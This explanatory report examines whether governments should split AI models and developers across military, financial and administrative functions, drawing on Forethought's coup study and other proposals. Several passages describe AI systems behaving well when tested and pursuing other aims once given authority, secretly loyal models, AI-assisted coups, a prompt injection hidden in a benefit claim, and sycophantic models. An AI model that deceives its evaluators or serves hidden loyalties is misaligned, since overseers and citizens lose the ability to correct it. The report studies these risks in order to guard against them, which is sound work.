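# Separating AI systems across military, financial and administrative functions

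## What exactly would be separated?

Some AI governance researchers propose separating the AI systems that run a country's armed forces, financial system and public administration. They argue that no single model, and no single company's models, should run all three, so that a fault in one model, or a person who controls it, could not affect them all at once.

The question hardly arose with older software, because a tax office and an air force bought programs that different people had written for different jobs, with little in common beyond an operating system. But a single general-purpose AI model can summarise an intelligence report, check a loan application and answer a question about housing benefit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one.

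Many AI systems are narrower. Brookings points out in *The myth of the monolith* that vision systems and control agents have little to do with language models. The software that steers a drone and the software that scores card payments for fraud will probably stay separate even without a rule. The proposal matters most for general models, which a government could use for almost any function.

### The three functions

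The military function covers planning (which forces go where, and when), targeting (turning sensor data into a ranked list of things to strike), logistics (fuel, spare parts, ammunition) and cyber operations (attacking an enemy's networks and defending one's own). General models already do some of this work. *Drawing the Line* (Fudan University, 2026) describes Agent Network, a programme of the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for campaign planning, battle management and decision support.

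In finance, the tasks are payments, credit, trading and supervision. A payment system moves money between accounts and screens transfers for fraud and sanctions. Lenders decide who may borrow and at what rate, traders buy and sell bonds and currencies, and supervisors read banks' reports for signs of trouble. Private firms do most of this work in most countries, so a separation rule for finance would have to cover banks as well as ministries.

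The administrative function, the one most citizens encounter, covers deciding who qualifies for a benefit, assessing tax returns and choosing which to audit, issuing building and residence permits, and keeping records of births, land and identity.

Military, financial and administrative functions overlap. The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 names warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" as its main areas, and the last of these includes much ordinary office work. A soldier's pension is a military matter when classified by ministry but an administrative one when classified by task. Freezing a foreign bank's assets is a financial act that can support a war. Anyone writing a separation rule has to choose how to classify functions, and that choice determines which systems the rule covers.

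### From base model to government system

A general-purpose system begins with a base model, a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. Engineers make one by running billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through a neural network, a program of simple connected units, and adjusting the strengths of the connections. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Few organisations can pay that, and fewer still can build a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time.

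Engineers next adapt the finished model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as a ministry's past rulings on benefit claims. They then connect it to other software, because a model alone is not a product. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

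The developer trains the base model, and the integrator is a contractor that builds it into a product or platform for an agency. (Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more widely, for anyone who designs, builds or adapts AI.) Sometimes one company does both jobs, but often two companies split them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that each fine-tune an OpenAI model on their own legal data, so a client comparing the two is comparing products built on the same base model. The armed forces also buy AI through integrators. According to press reports cited by Fudan University, Claude, a model from the developer Anthropic, reached a US military operation in Venezuela through the contractor Palantir.

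### The layers

"Using the same AI" can therefore mean several things, depending on which layer of the system two users have in common.

Chips and cloud computing are the bottom layer. Nearly all AI deployments depend on companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud for computing power, storage and networks, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). Chip supply is even more concentrated. prue (2025) writes in the blog post *AI in Government* that the vast majority of advanced AI work runs on Nvidia processors, so one flaw in their built-in software could disable models from several developers at once.

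The base model is the layer above the hardware. Two ministries share a base model when they run copies of the same weights, even if the copies are in different buildings and never communicate. Both copies have the same knowledge, habits and blind spots from training. How much power the developer keeps depends on where the copies run. If a ministry sends its requests to the developer's machines, the developer can change the model or cut off access, whereas a ministry that holds the weights on its own servers decides when to update.

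Separating functions by model is weaker than separating them by developer, because one developer may offer several base models. Even if those models differ a good deal, the same staff and management may have produced them using much of the same training data.

The next layer is the adapted version of the model. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour markedly with little data; Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. But most of the adapted model's knowledge still comes from the original weights. A contractor that adapts a model may still depend on its developer. In the arrangement described in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, the upstream company supplies both the model and the computers for fine-tuning it.

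The next layer is the integrator's platform, which includes the screens that officials see, the filters, the record of who asked what, and the connections to other software. This layer can connect what the lower layers keep separate. A government might buy models from four developers and run all of them through one contractor's platform, and prue worries about this with firms such as Palantir, which already work for multiple agencies.

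Data and permissions determine what a system may read and change. The top layer is the people who give the system orders. Machines that obey the same person are only weakly separated, which is one reason writers on coups focus so much on the chain of command.

### Separation, redundancy and compartments

In these debates, separation means using different models or developers for different functions, such as one for defence and another for tax. Redundancy means having several models for the same function, so that one can replace another. Compartmentalisation means limiting an AI system's data, permissions and communications, whoever made it. Computer security engineers make similar distinctions. MITRE's *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles* (2021) lists partitioning resources, managing diversity and maintaining redundancy as three different principles.

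A government can have any one of these without the others. If every ministry holds licences for models X and Y but runs X and keeps Y in reserve, the government has redundancy but no separation, because one model normally does all the work. If each ministry instead has its own model and no substitute, the functions are separate, but tax assessment stops if the tax ministry's developer goes bankrupt.

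Redundancy has a long history in military buying. From the 1960s through the 1980s, prue recounts, the US Department of Defense required that at least two plants be able to make each critical electronic component. The department's May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies, which it presented as protection against vendor lock-in, follow the same logic. Vendor lock-in is dependence on a supplier that is too difficult or expensive to leave, and with AI it can grow during ordinary use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents an economic model of competition between developers. In it, a customer that runs one developer's model collects user responses and prompt adjustments that help it adapt that same model family. Published configurations and tools let the customer carry over only some of this work to a rival's model. A backup model is therefore harder to switch to than it looks,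 unless someone keeps adapting and testing it.

### Three ministries, three contractors, one model

Suppose a government's defence, finance and social affairs ministries each hire a different contractor. The defence contractor builds a planning system, the finance contractor builds a tool that monitors payments and banks, and the third builds a system for benefit claims. The contractors compete and share no staff. All three independently picked the same base model because it scored best in their tests.

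| Layer | What the ministries have | Separate or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Defence uses its own secure data centre; the other two rent from one cloud company; all run on the same make of chip | Partly shared |
| Base model | One model from one developer | Shared |
| Adapted version | Three versions, each fine-tuned on a ministry's own documents | Separate, on a common base |
| Integrator's platform | Three contractors' products | Separate |
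| Data and permissions | Three databases and three sets of access rights | Separate |
| People who give orders | Three ministers and their officials | Separate, under one head of government |

A list of the government's contracts would show three suppliers and no overlap. Whether that list is reassuring depends on what goes wrong.

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a benefit claim, and the claims system obeys it and discloses other people's files. Because separation keeps the system from accessing bank data or war plans, the leak is limited to the social affairs ministry's files. But if the trick exploited a weakness in a base model that the finance ministry also uses, the fraudster can try it again there with a fair chance of success.

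The developer might also change the model for the worse, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to changes in its training signals, including the use of users' up and down votes. The company also admitted, as prue notes, that it had no specific test for the problem before release. If finance and social affairs reached the model through the developer's servers, a change like this would affect both. Defence, with its own copy, would keep the old version and any faults it had.

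Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an input. The three ministries could use different AI models and still fail together if they all relied on the same faulty population register.

Two other terms name faults that could sit in the shared layer. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend, as when a claims system learns to close cases quickly instead of correctly. A secret loyalty is a disposition to serve one person or group that someone deliberately trains into a model and tries to hide. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, compares such a model to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. In the three-ministries case, either fault would already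 be in the shared layer when the contractors fine-tuned their versions, so even honest contractors could pass it on. In April 2025 Forethought judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would still be very difficult, but expected it to become easier as AI takes over more of AI development.

### Advice and action

The three systems described so far could all be advisory. The claims system recommends a refusal and a caseworker decides; the payments tool flags a transfer and an analyst looks into it; the planning system proposes a route to an officer. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. If the three systems were agents, the claims system would stop the payment, the payments tool would freeze the account and the planning system would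 send the convoy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats the ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

The case for separation gets stronger when AI moves from advising staff to acting as an agent. When AI only advises, an error in the shared base model has to get past the staff of each function before it does harm there, and a caseworker and an army officer are unlikely to miss the same mistake. Human staff supply some of the diversity that the models lack, and that diversity is lost when agents act without them.

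Agents also need rights that advisers do not, such as permission to move money or alter a record, so the data and permissions layer matters far more for them. Least privilege, the rule that a system should have only the access its task requires, is the first of the Singapore Consensus's ten principles for managing agents. Agents can also pass tasks to other agents. A benefits agent that asks a tax agent for a claimant's income has a sensible reason to do so, but it opens a channel between two compartments. The Singapore Consensus lists systems of several interacting agents among the areas where research is still under way.

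The line between advising and acting is less clear in practice than in the definition. Fudan University reports that in May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Department of War's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces had used Palantir's Maven Smart System in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. Stanley described the AI tools as helping people make better decisions faster, so by his account they advised. But that is about 340 targets a day, and the total does not show how long anyone spent on each. Fudan University argues that human judgment carries weight only when the operator has adequate information, enough time, a genuine veto and a traceable record. Bengio and colleagues describe a related weakness, automation bias, in which people rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. A separation rule that covered only agents would leave out a system like Maven, even though its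 output may shape what the military strikes.

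## What could go wrong if one AI model or developer served all three functions?

A model or developer shared by all three functions could cause several kinds of failure. Some could happen with the AI that governments already use. Others, mainly those that end with someone seizing power, would require AI far more capable than today's.

### Shared faults, theft and lost service

A misaligned model could reach every ministry in a few ordinary steps. Suppose a developer trains a model partly on people's ratings, and it learns to please its users, as GPT-4o did in 2025. Testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the testers like the answers too. Contractors then fine-tune the model for tax, benefits and military planning, and all three versions keep the habit. Officials receive forecasts that are slightly too optimistic, and when a ministry uses a second copy of the model to check them, that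 copy approves them because it has the same flaw.

Much simpler software has already caused harm of this kind within one function. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag benefit applicants as high-risk, and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), the system was presumably selecting for features related to nationality and income, which the authorities did not intend. A more capable model could do worse by behaving well whenever it detects a test and pursuing other aims once it has authority. If it served only one ministry, early misbehaviour might alert people while the damage was still small, but copies in all three functions could hold back until they jointly controlled money, records and weapons.

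A shared flaw also helps attackers, even if the model has no aims of its own. A fraudster could practise a trick on a public version of the model, then use it on one ministry after another. Someone who stole the weights could run the model privately and test millions of inputs without the developer noticing. One theft from one company could therefore help an attacker prepare attacks on the army, the payment system and the tax office.

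Mistakes can also coincide without an attacker. Chin and colleagues argue that a few similar models trained on overlapping data make the same errors everywhere, while many people deciding separately make different ones. They cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses connected to their own software in late 2025. The estimate covers companies, not governments, so it is mainly relevant to the financial function.

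A slower danger is losing the service after coming to depend on it. To save money, a ministry might give work to a model and stop replacing the staff who leave, until nobody there can do the work by hand. The developer might then go bankrupt, or fall out with the government over how it may use the model, as Anthropic and the US Department of War did in 2026. Klarna, a payments company, had a milder version of this problem. Its AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats in 2024 and the company cut back on staff, but service got worse on unusual cases and Klarna started hiring again. One ministry could also rehire, or borrow people from another ministry. But if the military, financial and administrative functions all lost the same model in the same week, there would be far fewer people to borrow.

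Being able to withdraw its services would give the developer bargaining power over prices and policy, and it might never have to do so. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a government can lose control of its tax system even if no AI gains control of it.

### Coups without soldiers

In a 2025 study, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe a different danger, in which one person or a small group uses AI to take over a country. Military or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Davidson and his colleagues argue that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers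 to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse or go on strike. The study identifies three ways advanced AI could remove this check.

One risk is that AI staff are made openly loyal to a leader. A head of government might argue that AI should replace officials or soldiers because it is more efficient or because a rival country is doing the same. The designers would then have to decide what the AI should do when the leader's orders conflict with the law. This is hard even for honest designers, because the leader's authority is mostly legitimate and courts may disagree about what is legal. If a crisis cuts the discussion short, the AI could enter service with an instruction to obey both the leader and the law but no clear rule on which comes first. If the leader later gives an illegal order, the AI may carry it out, and the officials or soldiers who would have refused will already have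 been replaced.

Another risk is a secret loyalty, which could begin inside a developer long before any government buys the product. A chief executive could replace research staff with AI systems that obey him and tell them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would train its successors in the same way. By the time an army tests the finished product, AI systems inside the company may have worked hard to make it pass. According to the study, company leaders are a likelier source of secret loyalties than officials or foreign spies. If the same developer also supplied the treasury and the civil service, the executive would have secretly loyal systems there too.

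The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Developers may withhold dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking or weapons design, from the public and most employees, while a few executives or senior officials keep full access. These people could break into military systems that they neither built nor command. If one developer's AI had designed most of those systems, they would probably share weaknesses, and finding a few could give access to many systems. Exclusive access also makes the other two routes easier, because a person with the best AI can hide a loyalty that nobody else has the skill to find.

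According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, partly by persuading them that the matter was settled. In one of its scenarios, which does not require robot soldiers, an army has several AI advisers available, but most personnel rely on the same one because it is the best. A few officers with access to powerful hacking tools break into it and use it to tell the whole army at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters take the main government buildings while everyone else stays put.

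### How capable the AI would have to be

The study assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. It also assumes machines that can do physical work, including robots that fully replace soldiers. The authors calculate that if AI ran as efficiently as a human brain by 2030, a company could run between one and ten billion copies. In April 2025 they wrote that existing systems fell far short of these abilities, and that there was broad disagreement about whether and when AI would surpass human experts. They reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years, and they themselves considered it probable enough to be worth studying.

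As of 2026, some of these abilities are much closer than others. Hacking is among the closest. Chin and colleagues recount Anthropic's 2025 report that a group, allegedly backed by a state, had used the company's Claude Code tool throughout an espionage operation, with the AI carrying out much of the tactical work by itself. They also cite debates in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents once it had basic facts about the person it was debating. Autonomous weapons have reportedly been used in Libya and Ukraine. But no army has replaced its soldiers with robots, and no developer has handed its research entirely to AI, so the study's most dramatic scenarios still depend on further progress. The risk from a shared adviser requires much less progress, and the risks from a shared flaw or a lost supplier require none.

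### A single national project

In the United States, a congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Forethought's study argues that such a project would raise the risk of a coup. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties. Its own checks would be unreliable, because the AI systems doing the checking might share the hidden loyalty. There would also be no comparable rival to supply models that could monitor the project's models in high-stakes settings.

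A project without competitors would also have less reason to share its best models, so access to them would narrow. The government and the armed forces would depend on one provider for all their AI, which the study calls a single point of failure because any hidden loyalty or security hole would be in every system they used.

The passage is about who develops AI, while a separation rule is about who uses which model. A country with five developers could still buy everything from one of them. If it had only one, it could not separate its functions by developer, however many contractors it hired.

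### Why failing together could be worse than failing separately

Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose that any base model has a 10% chance of hiding a serious fault. If all three functions share a model, there is a 10% chance that all of them fail and a 90% chance that none does. If they use three models whose faults arise independently, the chance that at least one function fails rises to about 27%, but the chance that all three fail drops to 0.1%. The expected number of failures is 0.3 in both cases. Separation therefore reduces the expected harm only if functions do more damage by failing together than by failing at different times. (Models trained in similar ways probably share some faults, which would reduce the difference between the two cases.)

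Joint failure is probably worse than separate failures because working functions can cover for a failed one. Soldiers can distribute food when benefit payments stop, and a government can borrow when tax collection breaks down. Functions also check one another. A treasury may notice military spending that nobody can explain, but it is less likely to if the same model wrote the army's accounts and audited them. Officials can also make a new regime unworkable after a coup by refusing to cooperate, since a general who holds the capital still needs someone to pay the troops and run the ministries. If the plotters' AI already does that work, strikes and civil disobedience may have little effect, as Forethought notes.

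In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower kind of reinforcement that needs neither a plot nor a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so firms have to satisfy people who earn wages. A government funded by taxes on those wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content.

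If AI does the work, wages shrink and money flows to the owners of AI or to AI-run businesses. These owners and businesses use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which makes them richer. The state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits and has less reason to represent its citizens. It may also use AI to influence what people believe, which makes it harder for them to organise against the change. Protecting workers through politics therefore becomes harder too, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become irreversible.

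This supports the worry about several functions at once, but it is weak support for using several developers. In this account, competition drives the process, because companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to companies that don't. Three rival developers could bring it about as easily as one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI would keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence, as such scenarios assume. A society with failing institutions might struggle to keep building data centres and chip factories, which could stall the process.

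### The argument for fewer developers

Several developers may race one another, cutting safety work to release a model first, and they give thieves several sets of weights to steal. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note, takes both points seriously. It accepts that one Western project would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could slow the companies down and rivals have reasons to expose each other's unsafe products. Racing between the United States and China might get worse if China responded by merging its own projects.

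According to the note, a single project would probably have better protection and fewer places to attack, but it would also be a more tempting target, so it is unclear whether theft would become less likely. The note tentatively concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising would be harmful on balance because it concentrates power. It also considers letting many companies adapt the central project's models and compete to sell them. That would limit the project's commercial power, but a government that bought from three of these companies would, like the three ministries, have separate products built on one shared base. Forethought is more open to a joint project run by several countries, which it tentatively favours in a work-in-progress note of January 2026, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

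A harder objection is that preventing human coups could make an AI takeover more likely. A reader raised this in an online discussion of the coup study. Suppose a human dictator would destroy 10% of the value of the future, an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it, and a dictator would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Raising the chance of dictatorship by one percentage point then lowers expected value by 0.1 points. But if dictatorship displaces other outcomes in proportion to how likely they are, and an AI takeover has a 20% chance, the same change adds back about 0.2 points by making an AI takeover less likely. On these assumptions, preventing coups does harm whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%.

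The reply was that a dictatorship would not displace other outcomes in proportion to their likelihood. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI with force, and cannot have many people supervise it, because most people would oppose the plan. If the AI still hands power to the plotter, it was probably well aligned, so an AI takeover was already unlikely. A successful human coup would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. This seems a strong answer to the arithmetic, but it does not settle how much AI risk would remain after the coup, especially if the race between countries continued.

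Many precautions would reduce both the risk of a coup and the risk of an AI takeover. Searching models for hidden aims can reveal a secret loyalty or a misaligned goal, and security against insiders makes it harder for a person or an AI to tamper with training. But one of the study's authors agreed that some measures could trade one risk for the other. Using more developers could plausibly do this if it prolongs a race. So could the study's suggestion that military AI should sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists that it is legal. This would stop a coup leader from using the AI, but people who fear an AI takeover don't want a misaligned weapon to be able to reject human orders. An off-switch that works without the model's cooperation would reduce both risks, provided that no single person controls it.

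## What separations have been proposed?

No published proposal appears to assign one AI model to defence, another to finance and a third to administration. Researchers have proposed dividing other things, such as an army's weapons suppliers, the teams that train a model, or access to AI among the branches of government. The closest proposals to a split by function are Forethought's, which would have several independent developers build military AI, and prue's, which would use specialised systems for particular government tasks. Neither would stop one developer from working for both the army and the tax office.

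### Several suppliers for one army

Forethought's coup study recommends that armed forces build their AI with systems from several independent developers to guard against secret loyalties. For autonomous weapons, it calls this "balance of production".

Suppose three manufacturers each build a third of a country's military drones. If the head of one company secretly makes its drones loyal to him, the government still controls the other two-thirds of the fleet. But if all three manufacturers use one developer's AI to design and pilot their drones, someone at that developer could corrupt the whole fleet without any manufacturer knowing. Balance of production therefore requires several AI developers as well as several manufacturers.

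Forethought proposes that subverting any one provider's systems should not be enough for a coup, but it sets no limit on the share of weapons one provider can supply. A third of them might be enough if nobody else intervened, so the rule works only if the uncompromised weapons and their commanders respond in time.

The rule also applies within a single function. A government could divide its drone orders among developers A, B and C but buy all its tax and banking systems from A. To have at least two developers in each of the three functions and no developer in more than one, it would need at least six developers, which is probably more than most countries could find.

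Forethought expects governments to impose such rules through procurement, regulation and legislation. It reports "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best and presents its list as preliminary. It also warns that overcautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make the rules harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

### Several commanders

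Buying from several developers does not help if a head of state can lawfully order all the drones to attack. Forethought therefore also wants to divide command among more people, and describes two ways to do it. Junior officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large force only through them. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act as one unit but obey only orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court could perhaps veto unlawful orders.

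Either way, a plotter would need other people's cooperation, as in a human army. Forethought's later list, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, cites South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, when several commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse. The list adds a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command and technical limits on where weapons can operate. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time.

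Distributed command divides authority among people, so it could work even if every weapon ran the same model. But it would fail against a secret loyalty, because a disloyal weapon could ignore all of its officers. An army would therefore need both distributed command and different models across its weapons. The later list also notes that some of its rules may slow AI adoption, and that a democracy has to survive foreign competition to be worth protecting. It favors safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

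### Walls inside the developer

Forethought also proposes separating duties inside AI developers to make hidden loyalties harder to plant. Different teams would control different stages of the work, even after AI could do all of it. Several people would review each piece of code. As soon as training ended, staff would also take a digital fingerprint of the weights. This short value is calculated from the weights and changes if anyone alters them. Staff would keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places so they could check later for tampering.

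A fingerprint can reveal changes made after training but not a loyalty that someone trained in, which the teams and reviewers would have to catch. The developer would run these controls itself unless a government made them a condition of its contracts. This is a weakness because Forethought considers company leaders the most likely source of secret loyalties. Forethought wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders, but notes that such measures could slow research or create legal risks for the company.

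The most explicit proposal for dividing military from civilian AI would do so within companies. New Lines Institute (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, recommended that large technology companies with defence contracts do more to compartmentalise the civilian and military sides of their AI development. This would not separate the functions by developer, since the army and a civilian ministry could still be customers of the same company. The company's two divisions would have the same chief executive and might start from the same base model. Compartmentalising them could keep military data away from commercial staff, but it would do much less against a loyalty that the company's own leaders had planted in the AI.

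### Specialised systems for particular tasks

prue's remedy for governments' reliance on a few similar models is a portfolio. Governments would keep large general models for broad, open-ended questions and buy smaller systems for specific functions, some of them designed to be easier to explain and audit. Procurement rules would demand diversity among model developers, contractors and chip makers. The strictest requirements would apply to national security, the courts and essential infrastructure, while less critical uses would face lighter ones.

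This is the closest to a split by function, but it has gaps. A small system for benefit claims may be a fine-tuned copy of the same large model that the army uses, with only its upper layers specialised. The tiers also depend on how officials rank their own systems. A tax office that ranked its AI as less critical could escape the strict requirements, even though it holds records on nearly every adult in the country.

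prue also suggests "ensemble governance", in which several different models analyse the same critical question and a person compares their answers. An official deciding whether a neighbour's troop movements were an exercise or an invasion would see where the models disagreed. This puts several models inside one function, and it helps only if they make different mistakes. prue cites a study of simulated war games in which all five models tested showed some form of escalation, so agreement among those five would not have been reassuring. The post illustrates the danger with a story in which several governments' AI systems misread minor drills as preparation for war, and prue calls this scenario "somewhat absurd and imperfect".

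El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue more broadly for specialisation in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, and name decentralisation and the separation of powers among the "friends of specialisation". They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks, however complicated it is inside. A model with a trillion parameters that only assesses benefit claims would be specialised by this definition. Defining generality this way would make a rule easier to enforce, because an inspector could check which requests a system accepts without having to understand its weights. The argument resembles the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of supplying AI as many bounded services.

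El-Mhamdi and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for restricting some specialised systems more heavily than general ones, which they compare to giving a general practitioner more freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist. They also address a statistical argument for generality. According to Stein's paradox, when estimating three or more separate quantities, pooling the data can give a lower expected total error than treating each quantity alone. On that basis, a system that learned from tax returns, bank transfers and benefit claims together might be more accurate than three separate ones.

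They reply that the result ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. A pooled system makes it easier to work out who is behind an anonymous record, and someone who corrupts one set of data can distort what the system does with the others. They make a similar point about connected services, citing the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud, which compromised US institutions and may have endangered the company's other customers. But they accept that a country might want an integrated system under its own control for national security. A defence ministry could use that argument against separation.

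### Who in government gets the AI?

Governments could also divide AI by office. In *AGI and the division of powers within government*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen imagined an AI that could judge policies better than human analysts, sometimes outguess financial markets and write better Supreme Court opinions. He asked who would be allowed to use it if it were expensive or restricted.

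Cowen asked whether any member of Congress could consult the government's AI, whether that would give incumbents an advantage over challengers, and whether the president could deny access to a rival candidate. He also asked whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would have access, and if so, whether that meant the chair, the whole interest-rate committee or the staff. He wondered whether Texas would build its own model. He proposed no answers, but his questions show that a rule that covered only ministries would be incomplete. Legislatures, opposition parties and central banks also act as checks, and they could lose influence if only the executive had the best AI.

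An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a president will inevitably have a custom-built model, partly because data leaks and malware make commercial tools unsuitable for strategic advice. A model that only advised the president would pose little threat to the separation of functions, but the threat would grow if the same model, or the preferences built into it, began to direct the agencies.

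In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture published by the Institute for Law and AI, law professor Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could let a US president direct the whole executive branch. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president should control all executive power, but one person has never been able to direct nearly 3 million employees across some 400 agencies. In Rozenshtein's scenario, engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then run every agency's memos and recommendations through it. The model could supply a presidential "opinion" on matters no president has time to consider, such as wetlands permits, organic food labels or rural broadband. Staff would occasionally check a sample of its decisions with the president to keep it accurate.

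Rozenshtein thinks today's tools are good enough for this. As evidence, he cites the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, which used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify replies to an early 2025 email asking federal employees to accept new terms or resign. Meta could not refuse because Llama's weights are public.

Using different developers for different agencies would do little to prevent this kind of central control. A president could have the same instructions written into one company's model at the defence department and another company's model at the tax agency, and both would apply the same preferences. To prevent this, agencies would need to control the instructions given to their own models and be free to disagree with the White House.

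Rozenshtein suggests requiring approval from Congress before the executive deploys highly capable AI, appointing an independent inspector general for AI, and training government models to follow the law. He acknowledges that a president can veto such a law or interpret it narrowly, that officials can classify a system as secret, and that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. He says he is "more confident in the diagnosis than the prescription". Ultimately, he suggests reconsidering the unitary executive theory so that professional independence and expert dissent survive inside the government.

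### Dividing power in society as a whole

Two further proposals borrow from constitutional design and say little about individual ministries. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society beside the people, the state and private enterprises. They claim only that others already have to treat AI outputs as decisions, as when a bank freezes an account because a fraud detector flagged it. They do not claim that AI is conscious or a legal person. They track five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control of data and information), narrative (shaping opinion), authoritative (command that people accept as legitimate) and physical.

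They want to arrange domains such as health, finance and security so that no single actor becomes the final arbiter in all of them at once, which comes close to the idea behind separating functions. Their proposals include a local veto over AI projects, human override in high-stakes decisions, expiry dates on AI's authority, and a ban on AI decisions in areas such as asylum and criminal sentencing. None of these determines which model serves which domain. They also suggest publicly owned AI, which would make the state less dependent on companies, but every ministry might then run the same public model.

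Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their analysis to liberal democracies with market economies. They warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall, and leave the details of which policies fit which kinds of power to later work.

In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Stanger (2026) proposes dividing AI by community, with a federation of small systems under local institutions, mainly public libraries. A county historical society might keep one that answers questions about land deeds and old newspapers and cites a source for each answer. Its computing power would be capped, and it would be retired after three years unless the society's board renewed it.

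Stanger would also require proof of identity to use dangerous capabilities, prevent operators from reading what users do, and let people take their accumulated history to a rival provider. She wants civil society to found the system because a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. Her example is Meta, whose chief executive abandoned fact-checking in January 2025 without consulting the oversight board the company had set up. She estimates that the first 100 to 150 institutions would cost about $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and the full system $50 billion to $75 billion over five.

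A federation like this would give citizens an alternative to the big developers, but the army and the treasury could still share one model. Her rule on moving between providers is more relevant to ministries. If a ministry could take its records and adaptations to another developer, it would be less locked in, and a separation rule would be cheaper to follow.

The table compares the proposals, using the layers from the three-ministries example where they apply.

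| Proposal | What it would divide | Layer | Who would enforce it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: balance of production | Military suppliers and the developers behind them | Base model and finished weapon | Government buyers, regulators and legislators | How large a share one provider may have |
| Forethought: distributed command | Control of autonomous weapons | People who give orders | Legislators and armed forces, perhaps courts | How to keep a leader from removing the rule |
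| Forethought: separation of duties | Stages of training and code review | Base model | Developers, or governments through contracts | Who can overrule a chief executive |
| New Lines Institute | Civilian and military development within a company | Developer's teams | The company | Whether both sides may use one base model |
| prue | Systems by task and importance | Chips, models and contractors | Government buyers | Whether different models make different mistakes |
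| El-Mhamdi and colleagues | Systems by the tasks outsiders can request | Finished system | Regulators, by implication | Whether one developer may supply them all |
| Marginal Revolution | Access among branches, parties and the central bank | People who use the AI | Nobody named | Who should have access |
| Rozenshtein | Judgment within the executive branch | Instructions and people | Congress, courts and an inspector general | How to overcome vetoes and secrecy |
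| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Power among people, state, enterprises and AI | Society's institutions | Courts, oversight bodies and local communities | Which model serves which domain |
| Stanger | AI services by community | Model, platform and data | Boards of local institutions | What the army and treasury would use |

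## How many AI suppliers does the US military use, and what did changing them involve?

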